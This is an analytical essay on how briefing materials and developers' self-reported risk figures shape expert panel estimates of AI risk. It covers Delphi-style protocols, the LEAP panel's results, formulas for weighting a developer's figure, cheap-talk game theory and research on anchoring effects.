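# How briefing materials and developers' own figures shape panel estimates of AI risk

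## Outside panels, their packets and the figures developers publish

In AI risk assessment, a panel is a group of experts or skilled forecasters who each estimate the probability of some harm, for example that criminals using a new AI model will cause damage above a certain sum within a year. The organisers then combine these estimates into one. To inform their estimates, panelists read a packet, which is everything the organisers give them: test results, risk models, background text, earlier estimates and the wording of the question itself. The company that built the model, which has an interest in the answer, may supply some of this material.

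Organisers turn to panels mainly because they lack data on harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that few data exist on harm directly traceable to AI systems, so expert judgement has to fill the gap, as it has long done in the nuclear power industry. Capability tests are more plentiful, but they don't measure harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat a capability score as an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. A test result showing that a model can write working attack code doesn't show how many people would use it for that, against whom, or how often they would fail for other reasons.

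A developer knows its own model best but usually wants to release it, so it matters who judges the risks. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which developers model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with a limit set in advance. They present this as one option among several and leave open who should do the modelling and who should do the auditing.

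### How a panel reaches its estimate

Most such procedures descend from Delphi, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Panelists answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator then sends them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and everyone answers again. The organisers decide how many rounds to run. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the others.

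The IDEA protocol, which Murray and colleagues follow and describe as a modified Delphi, is named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Panelists first read the packet, then each privately writes down an estimate, normally a range and a best guess, with reasons. A facilitator shows them all the estimates without names, and they discuss why the estimates differ. For example, someone may have misread the question or know of a study the others missed. The panelists don't have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, often by averaging them.

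Panelists all read the same packet before they see one another's numbers. Averaging their estimates reduces errors that differ from person to person, since some guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce an error that everyone picked up from the packet.

A panel need not estimate the final harm in one go. Murray and colleagues split the risk from a given type of cyberattack into factors that multiply:

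expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attack takes several steps and each can fail, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. In an invented example, 100 attackers each make two attempts a year. Each attempt has three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and each success causes $1 million in damage. An attempt then succeeds 5% of the time, so on average ten attacks succeed each year and the expected damage is $10 million. If help from an AI model raises the probability of the last step from 0.25 to 0.4, the chance of success rises to 8% and the expected damage to $16 million. The 5% is the baseline, the probability of success without AI help, and the rise from 5% to 8% is the uplift.

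Murray and colleagues first establish the baseline, then ask experts how much each factor would rise for a model with a given test score. They ask for a most likely value and a confidence interval, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from those intervals, to get a spread of totals. Because the factors multiply, a panelist who doubles one factor after reading one document also doubles the total.

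### What goes into the packet, and who writes it

| Part of the packet | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|
| The question, the rules for settling it, and the answer scale | The organisers |
| Background text and baselines | The organisers, drawing on official statistics and academic papers |
| Earlier estimates | Other panels, individual researchers, forecasting platforms |
| The risk model | The organisers, an outside research group or the developer |
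| Capability tests | The developer, or outside testers to whom the developer gives access |
| The developer's figure: a probability, a risk grade or a threshold verdict | The developer |

In practice the boundaries are less neat, because a risk model can lay out the steps of an attack and also suggest how likely it is. In July 2026 Matthew van der Merwe published a report on cyberattacks against the US power grid, part of GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series. He writes that a catastrophic attack would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. A panel that reads this before estimating has both a definition of the event and a strong reason to think it unlikely. Both may be sound, but they depend on one author's choice of what counts as a catastrophe and what to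 compare it with.

The developer matters most in the last two rows of the table. Touzet and colleagues list outside researchers' lack of access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a source of uncertainty about AI risk. Outside testers can examine only what the developer gives them access to, and the developer may withhold evidence.

### What one panel received

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, 60 superforecasters (people selected for accurate forecasts in past tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so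 it was not wholly an outside panel. Members can decline questions on which they hold inside information, and several did.

For each question, the organisers supply historical baselines and detailed resolution criteria, which are the rules they will later use to decide what happened. A baseline in LEAP is a recent known value of the quantity being forecast, a looser sense than in the cyberattack example. Panelists answer five or six questions alone on a web platform and write out their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or less than nine minutes a question, although the timer stops whenever someone leaves the page to look something up.

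This packet is light by the institute's own standards. Hadshar writes that 169 forecasters in its 2022 tournament on existential risk worked through four stages of deliberation from June to October. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a smaller project in 2023, which involved eight weeks of background reading, forecasting and discussion. Over that time, the median member of the sceptical group put in 80 hours and the median member of the worried group 31. In an exchange beneath the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a team member explained that the institute tends to run its risk work as separate projects so that it can bring in people who know the risk model intimately. LEAP members were not chosen for that knowledge, so their answers to risk questions presumably depend more on the information on the question page.

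LEAP took up catastrophic risk in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists gave the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, once for any cause and once for catastrophes directly caused by AI. The threshold is an old one for the institute; in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gives much the same definition for the 2022 tournament. For AI catastrophe the organisers also supplied two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

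| AI-caused catastrophe | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A separate question covered a much less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%. The 1%, 5% and 62% figures could each be reported as what "experts" think is the risk of serious harm from AI by mid-century. All three came from the same panel in the same three weeks, and they differ because of what the organisers wrote.

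This problem is worse in comparisons between panels. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is at least ten times LEAP's median for 2030, even in the rapid world. The two groups may disagree, or they may be using different definitions, since "catastrophic" need not mean the death of a tenth of humanity. A reader cannot tell which from the headline numbers alone. The estimates also depend on the stipulated conditions. The study's paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only five risks stayed above 10% under a scenario with pragmatic mitigations.

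Scenarios can also constrain an answer. In LEAP's first wave, panelists divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress, and a critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that these were the only options. A panelist who expected something outside all three could not record that view.

Another early question shows how a baseline can go wrong. Panelists forecasting what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030 saw a current value of 2%, which the organisers had taken from an academic working paper. A later revision of the paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert had answered 18%, nine times the value shown and a little over four times the revised midpoint. Panelists who reasoned in multiples of the current value would presumably have answered higher had they seen 4.1%,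 while those who thought directly about offices in 2030 might have given the same answer. Murphy and colleagues report both values, but the forecasts cannot show which kind of reasoning was more common.

Nothing in the institute's account of the ninth wave suggests that it gave panelists a developer's own probability of catastrophe. Panelists still learned what developers say and do, because they follow the news. Asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, those who expected it early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) offers a clearer example, from a question on whether AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a statement by Google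 DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one. Those with low forecasts mostly left it out or dismissed corporate pronouncements. Leaving developers' claims out of the packet therefore does not stop panelists from seeing them, and it means the organiser no longer knows which panelists have read them.

### What developers state about their own models

Developers publish a good deal about the dangers of their models, but few probabilities. Murray and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In these frameworks, the companies set thresholds for capabilities rather than for risk itself, attach safeguards to each threshold, and test whether their models have reached it. OpenAI, for example, labels its levels High and Critical. Touzet and colleagues found that most public risk estimates, including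 those from developers, also go no further than measuring capabilities. Both papers date from 2025, and frameworks change quickly. A developer that does grade the risk can use words such as "low" or "very low" instead of a number.

The law does not appear to require more. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) looked at the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. All three call for risk assessment but largely leave the method undefined. The Code of Practice under the EU Act goes furthest. Its signatories undertake to model and estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what they are. As they describe them, none of these rules obliges a developer to publish a probability of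 harm. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration, as Murray and colleagues note, requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Anchoring is the effect of a number seen beforehand on a later estimate, beyond what the number is worth as evidence. A panelist who reads "very low" has no number to anchor on, so she has to supply one. She may take the phrase to mean one in a hundred while her neighbour takes it to mean one in a million, and the organisers will not notice unless they ask. A threshold verdict carries even less information about the size of the risk, because a model just short of the line and a model far short of it receive the same verdict. Such statements may well sway a panel, but experiments with stated numbers do not directly show by how much.

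The packet still contains numbers, including baselines, test scores, measured uplift and other people's forecasts. For now, panelists are more likely to anchor on these than on a developer's probability of disaster. That could change if regulators adopted the scheme that Touzet and colleagues outline, which would set a numerical limit on developers' risk estimates. Each developer would then have to produce an estimate, and the independent experts auditing it would see that figure.

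### When a panel ought to move

Organisers hand out documents so that people will change their minds, so the packet's effects are not always contamination. A panelist might give a 4% probability that novices with a certain model's help could complete some dangerous laboratory task, then lower it to 2% after reading about a well-run trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. The organisers would have more reason to worry if she had stayed at 4%. Likewise, the LEAP experts whose median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in a slow world and 10% in a rapid one were doing what the organisers had asked.

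Now suppose the answer form had included a sample answer of 0.1%, only to show where the decimal point goes, and she had lowered her estimate to 1% instead of 2%. The trial is the same, and she has learned nothing more about the model. The change from 4% to 2% is warranted but the further change to 1% is not, where "warranted" means that a careful reasoner would make the change on the same evidence, knowing who supplied it.

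A developer's figure is harder to weigh than either the trial or the sample answer. The company has probably seen tests that nobody outside has seen, so its figure is evidence, but the company also gains if the panel's answer is low. Panelists should therefore move some way towards the figure, and a panel that ends up close to it was not necessarily captured, since the panel and the developer may both have read the same good evidence correctly. A panel can also move only as far as the evidence warrants and still get a bad answer. The panelists who took the 2% baseline for work hours at face value had no reason to doubt it, and the error was in the packet. The panel itself is at fault when it moves further than the evidence warrants, and nobody can measure that without first settling how far the evidence should have moved it.

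## How far a panel should move when it reads the developer's figure

Suppose a panel has put the probability of some harm at 2% and then learns that the developer puts it at 0.1%. One way to decide how far the panel should move is to treat both numbers as imperfect estimates of the same quantity, the probability that a careful reasoner would give after seeing all the relevant evidence. The panel should then give more weight to whichever source is usually closer to that probability.

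The arithmetic works better in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), than in plain probabilities. On that scale, a move from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as a move from 1% to 10%. If a panel averaged plain probabilities, a developer's figure of 0.1% would have almost the same effect as one of 0.001%, although the second is a far stronger claim.

### The weighting formula

The variances σp² and σd² measure how widely the panel's and the developer's errors scatter. The correlation between those errors, ρ, is positive when the two sides tend to be wrong in the same direction. The developer's bias, b, is the amount by which it shifts its figure on average, and it is negative for a developer that understates the risk. The panel first removes the bias and then averages:

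combined estimate = (1 − w) × panel's estimate + w × (developer's figure − b)

The error of this average has the variance

(1 − w)²σp² + w²σd² + 2w(1 − w)ρσpσd

The best weight w makes that variance as small as possible. Differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives

w = (σp² − ρσpσd) / (σp² + σd² − 2ρσpσd)

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the weight reduces to σp²/(σp² + σd²), so a panel should move further the noisier its own estimate is compared with the developer's. This agrees with an older result. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, set out a Bayesian framework in which a decision-maker treats an expert's opinion as evidence and updates on it. Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, then proved that a decision-maker who consults a single calibrated expert should multiply their own probability distribution by the expert's. An expert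 is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the product has the same average as the formula gives with ρ = 0.

In the example, the log-odds are −3.89 for 2% and −6.91 for 0.1%. With w = 0.3 and no bias, the combined value is 0.7 × (−3.89) + 0.3 × (−6.91) = −4.80, which converts back to about 0.8%. A weight of 0.3 would be right if, for instance, the errors were independent and the developer's typical error were about one and a half times the panel's. Other assumptions give very different answers from the same two numbers:

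| Developer's typical error | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the panel's | w = 0.80, estimate 0.18% | w = 1.00, estimate 0.10% | w = 1.33, estimate 0.04% |
| Equal to the panel's | w = 0.50, estimate 0.45% | w = 0.50, estimate 0.45% | w = 0.50, estimate 0.45% |
| One and a half times the panel's | w = 0.31, estimate 0.8% | w = 0.14, estimate 1.3% | w = −0.24, estimate 4.0% |

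In the last cell, the panel raises its estimate after reading a low figure. This can make sense if the two sides share most of their errors and the developer's are larger, because whatever pulled the developer's figure far down probably also pulled the panel's estimate down by a smaller amount.

The developer may understate the risk. If the panel thinks the developer states a third of the odds it really believes, b is −ln 3, or −1.10. The corrected figure is 0.3%, and with w = 0.3 the panel should end at 1.1% instead of 0.8%. If the panel thinks the developer divides its odds by ten, the panel should end at 1.6%. At a factor of about twenty, the corrected figure equals the panel's own 2%, and the panel should not move. A panel that suspects a larger factor should raise its estimate, because such a developer would have published a figure below 0.1% if the risk were really 2%.

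A panel will rarely know b that precisely, and its uncertainty about b adds to σd². Suppose the panel's own error has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the errors are independent, and w would be 0.3 if b were known. If the panel's uncertainty about b has a standard deviation of 2, a factor of about seven in the odds, w falls to 0.14. With threefold shading as its best guess, the panel should then end at 1.5%.

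### Counting the same evidence twice

The panelist in the earlier example went from 4% to 2% after reading about a laboratory trial, which roughly halved her odds. She then learns that the developer also estimates 2%. If the developer also started at 4% and read the same trial, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 2%. If she treats the developer's figure as a second reason to halve her odds, she counts the trial twice and ends at 1%.

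But suppose the developer got from 4% to 2% through a separate test that she hasn't seen. Someone with both results would halve the odds twice, and 1% would be the right answer. The weighted average can't distinguish these cases, since any average of 2% and 2% is 2%. It treats each number as a complete guess with some error and doesn't add up separate pieces of evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* addresses this problem for experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. A panel therefore needs to know what the developer's figure is based on as well as the figure itself.

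Shared evidence also limits how much confidence agreement should give. When the panel and the developer have equal variances σ², the variance of the combined estimate is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If the errors are independent, the second reading halves the variance. If the correlation between the errors (ρ) is 0.9, it removes only 5% of the variance, and at ρ = 1 it removes nothing. A panel and a developer that both read the developer's own tests could agree closely and both be wrong for the same reason.

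The same arithmetic applies within a panel whose members all read one packet. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and it describes the upper limits on that number as often "remarkably low". If all panelists are equally accurate and every pair has errors correlated at 0.8, twenty of them are as informative as about 1.2 independent panelists, and adding more can never raise that figure above 1.25.

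There seems to be no estimate of ρ for AI panels and developers, but economic forecasting gives some idea of how high it can go. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) studied forecasts of US output growth from four major econometric models between 1971 and 1982. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. They then combined the forecasts with a many-source version of the formula above, estimating the weights from the previous 20 quarters of errors. A plain average had a 9.2% lower mean absolute error. In one extreme case, with weights estimated from only five quarters, the formula produced a forecast of −9.0%, although the four forecasts ranged from 3.3% to 8.5% and actual growth was 6.8%.

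But small changes in the estimated correlations moved the weights a great deal. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) likewise trace negative weights to high positive correlations and warn that a small estimation error can shift both the weights and the forecast. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* reports that weighted averages that try to account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice. A panel should therefore be wary of the negative weight in the table above, even though it is correct under its assumptions.

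Clemen and Winkler defend the plain average for forecasters who are "in the same 'league'", so that nobody has a reason to favour one over another. A panel and a developer differ in what they have seen and what they stand to gain, so this defence doesn't show that the panel should average its estimate with the developer's.

### Why a bare number may carry little information

The formula treats b as fixed, like the error of a thermometer that always reads two degrees low, but a developer can respond to the correction. If panels routinely tripled developers' odds, a developer could divide its odds by another factor of three before publishing. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the message doesn't itself prove anything.

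*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only the range in which its information lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver learns more in the best available equilibrium when the two sides' interests are closer.

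For example, suppose the risk lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every position equally likely beforehand, and the developer always wants the panel to settle 0.1 below the truth. If the panel believed exact figures, a developer that knew the risk was 0.5 would report 0.4. The panel can still trust a coarser report that the risk is "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and it settles at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer that knows the risk is 0.8 wants the panel to settle at 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it gains nothing by lying. A developer that knows the risk is 0.6 wants 0.5, so it prefers the lower message, which is also true. With this much bias, the panel can't rely on any finer set of messages, and once the bias reaches 0.25, no message informs the panel.

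Under these assumptions, a developer that published 0.137% would tell the panel no more than one that published "low", because the developer could easily add the extra digits and the panel could not rely on them. The coarse risk grades that developers use may therefore lose less information than they appear to, at least when nobody can check the reasoning behind them. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, mention that economists have used the same model to explain why credit ratings are coarse.

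The panel can learn less from the developer's figure if the panel's answer feeds a yes-or-no decision. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that when a sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions, the sender's message is uninformative in every equilibrium. A developer that wants approval however dangerous its model is would be in that position, so its assurance alone should have no effect on the panel's estimate.

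Such a developer might still say something useful about which of its risks is larger. In an example Wolitzky gives, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one, no matter which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, a developer's ranking of cyber risk against biological risk might deserve more trust than its estimate of either. This works only if the developer doesn't care which risk the panel ranks higher, and a developer facing stricter rules for one of them would care. Wolitzky also doubts whether such equilibria survive small changes in the sender's preferences.

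People in laboratory experiments are more honest than theory predicts. In the experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005), senders' messages were more informative than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they would in equilibrium. Blume and colleagues call over-communication a persistent theme of such experiments. A panel therefore can't infer b directly from a developer's incentives. But people playing for small sums may be a poor guide to a company deciding whether to release a product, and a panel that gives a company's figure ordinary trust may be trusting it too much.

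The panel also has good reason to give the developer's figure a lot of weight, because the developer knows its model better, which makes σd small. If the developer's figure is unbiased, and its errors are independent of the panel's and typically half as large, the panel should move from 2% to 0.18%. The developer's figure also isn't always cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold evidence but can't lie, at the other. In between, lying is possible but carries a penalty. A developer that expects a regulator, a court or its customers to hold its figure against it later falls between the two ends, so its figure deserves more weight than an anonymous one would.

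How far a panel should move towards a developer's figure depends partly on whether anyone could show that the figure was wrong. This is difficult for rare events. If the harm doesn't occur, the evidence favours a forecast of 0.1% over one of 2% by only 0.999 to 0.98, a ratio of about 1.02. If it does occur, the ratio is 20 to 1 the other way, but by then the harm has happened. A developer would have more to lose by skewing its figures for more frequent events, such as how many attempts at misuse it will detect in the next six months.

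### What the panel doesn't know

To apply the formula properly, a panel would need to know σd, ρ and b, and it knows none of them. Estimating σd and b requires a record of developers' past probabilities set against outcomes, and developers have published few probabilities. Estimating ρ requires a record of both sides' errors on the same questions. Even σp is uncertain, because the spread among panelists leaves out any error they all share. Clemen and Winkler had about 45 quarters of outcomes for each series and still couldn't estimate useful weights. Winkler had already found, in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), that the combined answer is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence, so a rough guess at ρ doesn't solve the problem.

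Suppose a panel reads the 0.1% figure and moves from 2% to 0.5%. If its members believe the developer is unbiased, they have given its figure a weight of 0.46, which is reasonable if they think the developer is about as accurate as they are. If they believe the developer has divided its odds by three, they have given the corrected figure a weight of 0.73, which is reasonable only if they think the developer is considerably more accurate. A critic who thinks that the developer greatly understates the risk, or that the panel and the developer relied on the same flawed tests, would say the panel moved too far, and the shift alone doesn't show who is right.

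One panel's shift towards a developer's figure therefore isn't enough to show bias. The anchoring index, which psychologists use to measure how strongly a stated number pulls estimates, can't distinguish bias from learning either if the number might be informative. Separating the two requires an experiment in which the organisers control how informative the number is. In the simplest case, people know that the number comes from a random source, such as a spin of a wheel, so they should give it no weight.

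## How a stated number pulls an estimate

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune spin to a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% in a group whose number was 10, and 45% in a group whose number was 65. The 20-point gap was unjustified, since the participants had seen that the number came from a wheel.

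People can also supply the starting number themselves. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little from their starting numbers.

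### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this kind of experiment into a measurement. A calibration group first estimates a set of quantities without seeing any numbers. The experimenters take the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates and use them as the low and high anchors for other participants. The anchoring index is then

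index = (median answer after the high number − median answer after the low number) / (high number − low number)

An index of 0 means that the numbers had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the numbers did. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

The calibration group matters because the index depends on how extreme the anchors are. Plous's chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes experiments in which Quattrone and colleagues asked whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. These absurd numbers shifted answers as much as plausible ones did. Quattrone's team concluded that the effect grows as the anchor gets further from the answer people would have given without it, then levels off. Beyond that point, a more extreme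 anchor lowers the index even though the answers are just as distorted.

### Small probabilities

In percentage points, the index is a poor guide to the small probabilities that AI risk panels deal with. Take an invented experiment with two arms, which are groups to which the organisers assign panelists at random. One arm reads a figure of 0.01% and gives a median answer of 0.3%. The other reads 1% and answers 0.8%. In log-odds, the two figures are −9.21 and −4.60 and the two answers are −5.81 and −4.82, so

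index = (−4.82 + 5.81) / (−4.60 + 9.21) ≈ 0.21

The gap between the two arms' answers is about a fifth of the gap between the stated figures. The second arm's probability is 2.7 times the first's, and if it is multiplied by other factors, as in the cyberattack formula, the expected damage is also 2.7 times as high.

Plotted on a scale from 0 to 100%, the two arms' answers would be only half a percentage point apart, and a reader might well conclude that the figures had made no difference. Averaging in percentage points can even reverse the result. Suppose each arm has 20 members who all give their arm's median, except for one member of the low arm who answers 15%. The low arm's average rises to 1.0%, above the other arm's 0.8%. Averaging in log-odds instead gives the low arm 0.37%, still less than half the other arm's figure.

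The index in percentage points is 0.51 here, but it barely depends on how low the low figure was. If participants in the first arm had read 0.0001% and still answered 0.3%, the index would be 0.50. The log-odds index would fall to 0.11, because a figure a hundred times lower would have pulled the answers no further.

Experiments with stated probabilities show how much the choice of scale matters. For *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) sent family doctors in Iowa a description of a 32-year-old woman who might have a pulmonary embolism, an acute and potentially lethal disease. Some doctors first answered whether the chance was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90%. They then gave their own estimates. The researchers used the same two anchors when they asked HIV-positive patients in New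 York how likely a sexual partner was to become infected after a condom broke.

| Experiment | Numbers shown | Answers | Index in percentage points | Index in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Doctors, embolism | 1% and 90% | 23% and 53% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Patients, infection | 1% and 90% | 43% and 64% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Invented panel | 0.01% and 1% | 0.3% and 0.8% | 0.51 | 0.21 |

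The doctors' and patients' answers are averages, so their indices are only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, the invented panel looks much more strongly anchored than the doctors when measured in percentage points, and about equally anchored when measured in log-odds.

### Explanations, and what they predict for a panel

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have seen and adjust away from it, but stop too early. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) sets out a later version of this account step by step. A person checks whether the number is plausible, moves some distance if it isn't, checks again, and stops at the first value that seems plausible. A panelist who finds anything from 0.5% to 8% plausible would therefore stop near 0.5% after reading a developer's figure of 0.1%, and near 8% after reading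 one of 30%. Under this model, more time to adjust should improve her estimate.

Röseler and colleagues tested the prediction about time in four preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance. Across the 898 participants, time limits did not strengthen anchoring. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing figures that were half or double the true ones. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after the high figures than after the low ones, and a two-minute limit made no significant difference. However, people with the limit finished in about half the time without reporting that they felt more hurried, so this was a weaker test of time pressure than it looks. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that anchoring was stronger under cognitive load, when people had other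 demands on their attention, which fits the idea that adjusting takes effort.

Adjusting too little from a stated number would also distort estimates when a packet gives the probability of each step of an attack and the panel has to estimate the probability of the whole attack. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red, a 48% chance, than on a single draw with a 50% chance. They attribute this to people starting from the 90% and not coming down far enough. Panelists who see step probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 may likewise guess well above the correct 5%. If a harm could happen by any of several unlikely routes, the same error would make their total too low. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about each factor separately and using a simulation to do the multiplication.

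Mussweiler and Strack proposed instead that people who see a number recall evidence that fits it. According to Brewer and colleagues' account of this theory, people test whether the anchor could be right by searching their memory for facts that support it. They reject the anchor, but those facts are still fresh in their minds when they make their own estimate. If so, a panelist who had read 0.1% would think more readily of failed attacks and working safeguards, and her written reasons would differ from those of someone who had read 10%. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified, citing work from 2019 and 2021, and the metastudy's results also fit the adjustment theory better.

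Frederick and Mochon proposed a third explanation in 2012, that the number changes how people use the answer scale but not their beliefs about the world. After a panelist sees 0.1%, 2% looks large, so if she thinks the risk is moderate, she writes a smaller number than she otherwise would to express the same opinion. If so, her ranking of the risks and her view on whether the developer should release the model should stay the same. Brewer and colleagues found something like this in their study of doctors. The anchor moved the estimated chance of an embolism by 30 percentage points but had no measurable effect on whether the doctors chose to wait, test or treat, even though doctors who gave higher estimates generally chose more aggressive treatment. The researchers had expected the anchor to affect these choices too, and they leave open several explanations for why it didn't.

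*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers the related explanation that people avoid answers that feel extreme, and that an anchor makes distant answers feel extreme. A panelist who had settled on 2% might notice that this is twenty times the developer's figure and write 1% instead because it feels less extreme.

Lee and Morewedge (2021) emphasise the width of the range a person finds plausible. Suppose people who see a low number start at the bottom of their range and move only halfway to its midpoint, measured in log-odds, and people who see a high number do the same from the top. A panelist with a range from 0.1% to 10% would then answer about 0.3% after the low number and 3.3% after the high one, a tenfold difference. A panelist with a narrower range, from 0.5% to 2%, would answer 0.7% or 1.4%, a twofold difference. If this explanation is right, AI risk panels should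 be easy to anchor, because their members often find a wide range of probabilities plausible.

A panelist may also reasonably infer that someone showed her the number for a reason. Brewer and colleagues didn't tell their HIV-positive patients that the anchors were random, and they note that anchoring researchers commonly leave this out. A patient could suppose that nobody would ask about 90% if the chance were tiny. The metastudy found less anchoring when the number was less informative about the answer, as this explanation predicts. The explanation can't account for the wheel, unless the participants doubted that the spin was random. If panelists reason this way, part of their movement towards a developer's figure could be warranted, and telling them how the developer arrived at the figure should change how far they move.

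These explanations don't exclude one another, and a single panelist could both learn something from a figure and adjust too little from it.

### How large the effect is

Anchoring has held up in replication studies, unlike some other well-known findings in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 experiments in 36 samples, with 6,344 participants. They included four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, and all four showed a significant anchoring effect in every sample. The effect size, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers), ranged from 1.17 for the distance between San Francisco and New York to 2.42 for the number of babies born each day in the United States. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 2.42 means that a randomly chosen person who saw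 the high number would give a higher answer than one who saw the low number about 96% of the time.

Klein and colleagues gave participants the anchors as information about the answer, whereas the original experimenters had asked a question about them. Participants may therefore have had good reason for some of the shift in their estimates. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the metastudy found that telling participants whether the answer was above or below the anchor made little difference.

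The average effect across the literature is smaller. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average gap of 0.825 between answers given after high and low anchors, on a scale almost identical to d. With a gap of that size, someone shown the high anchor would give a higher answer than someone shown the low anchor about 72% of the time. The meta-analysis also reports extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones, but the effect remains large after correction.

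Suppose panelists' answers in log-odds had a standard deviation of 1.5. A gap of 0.825 standard deviations would then mean that panelists who saw the high figure gave odds 3.4 times those of panelists who saw the low one. The gap in an actual panel could differ a lot from this average, because about 94% of the variation in the meta-analysis comes from differences between studies beyond what chance would produce.

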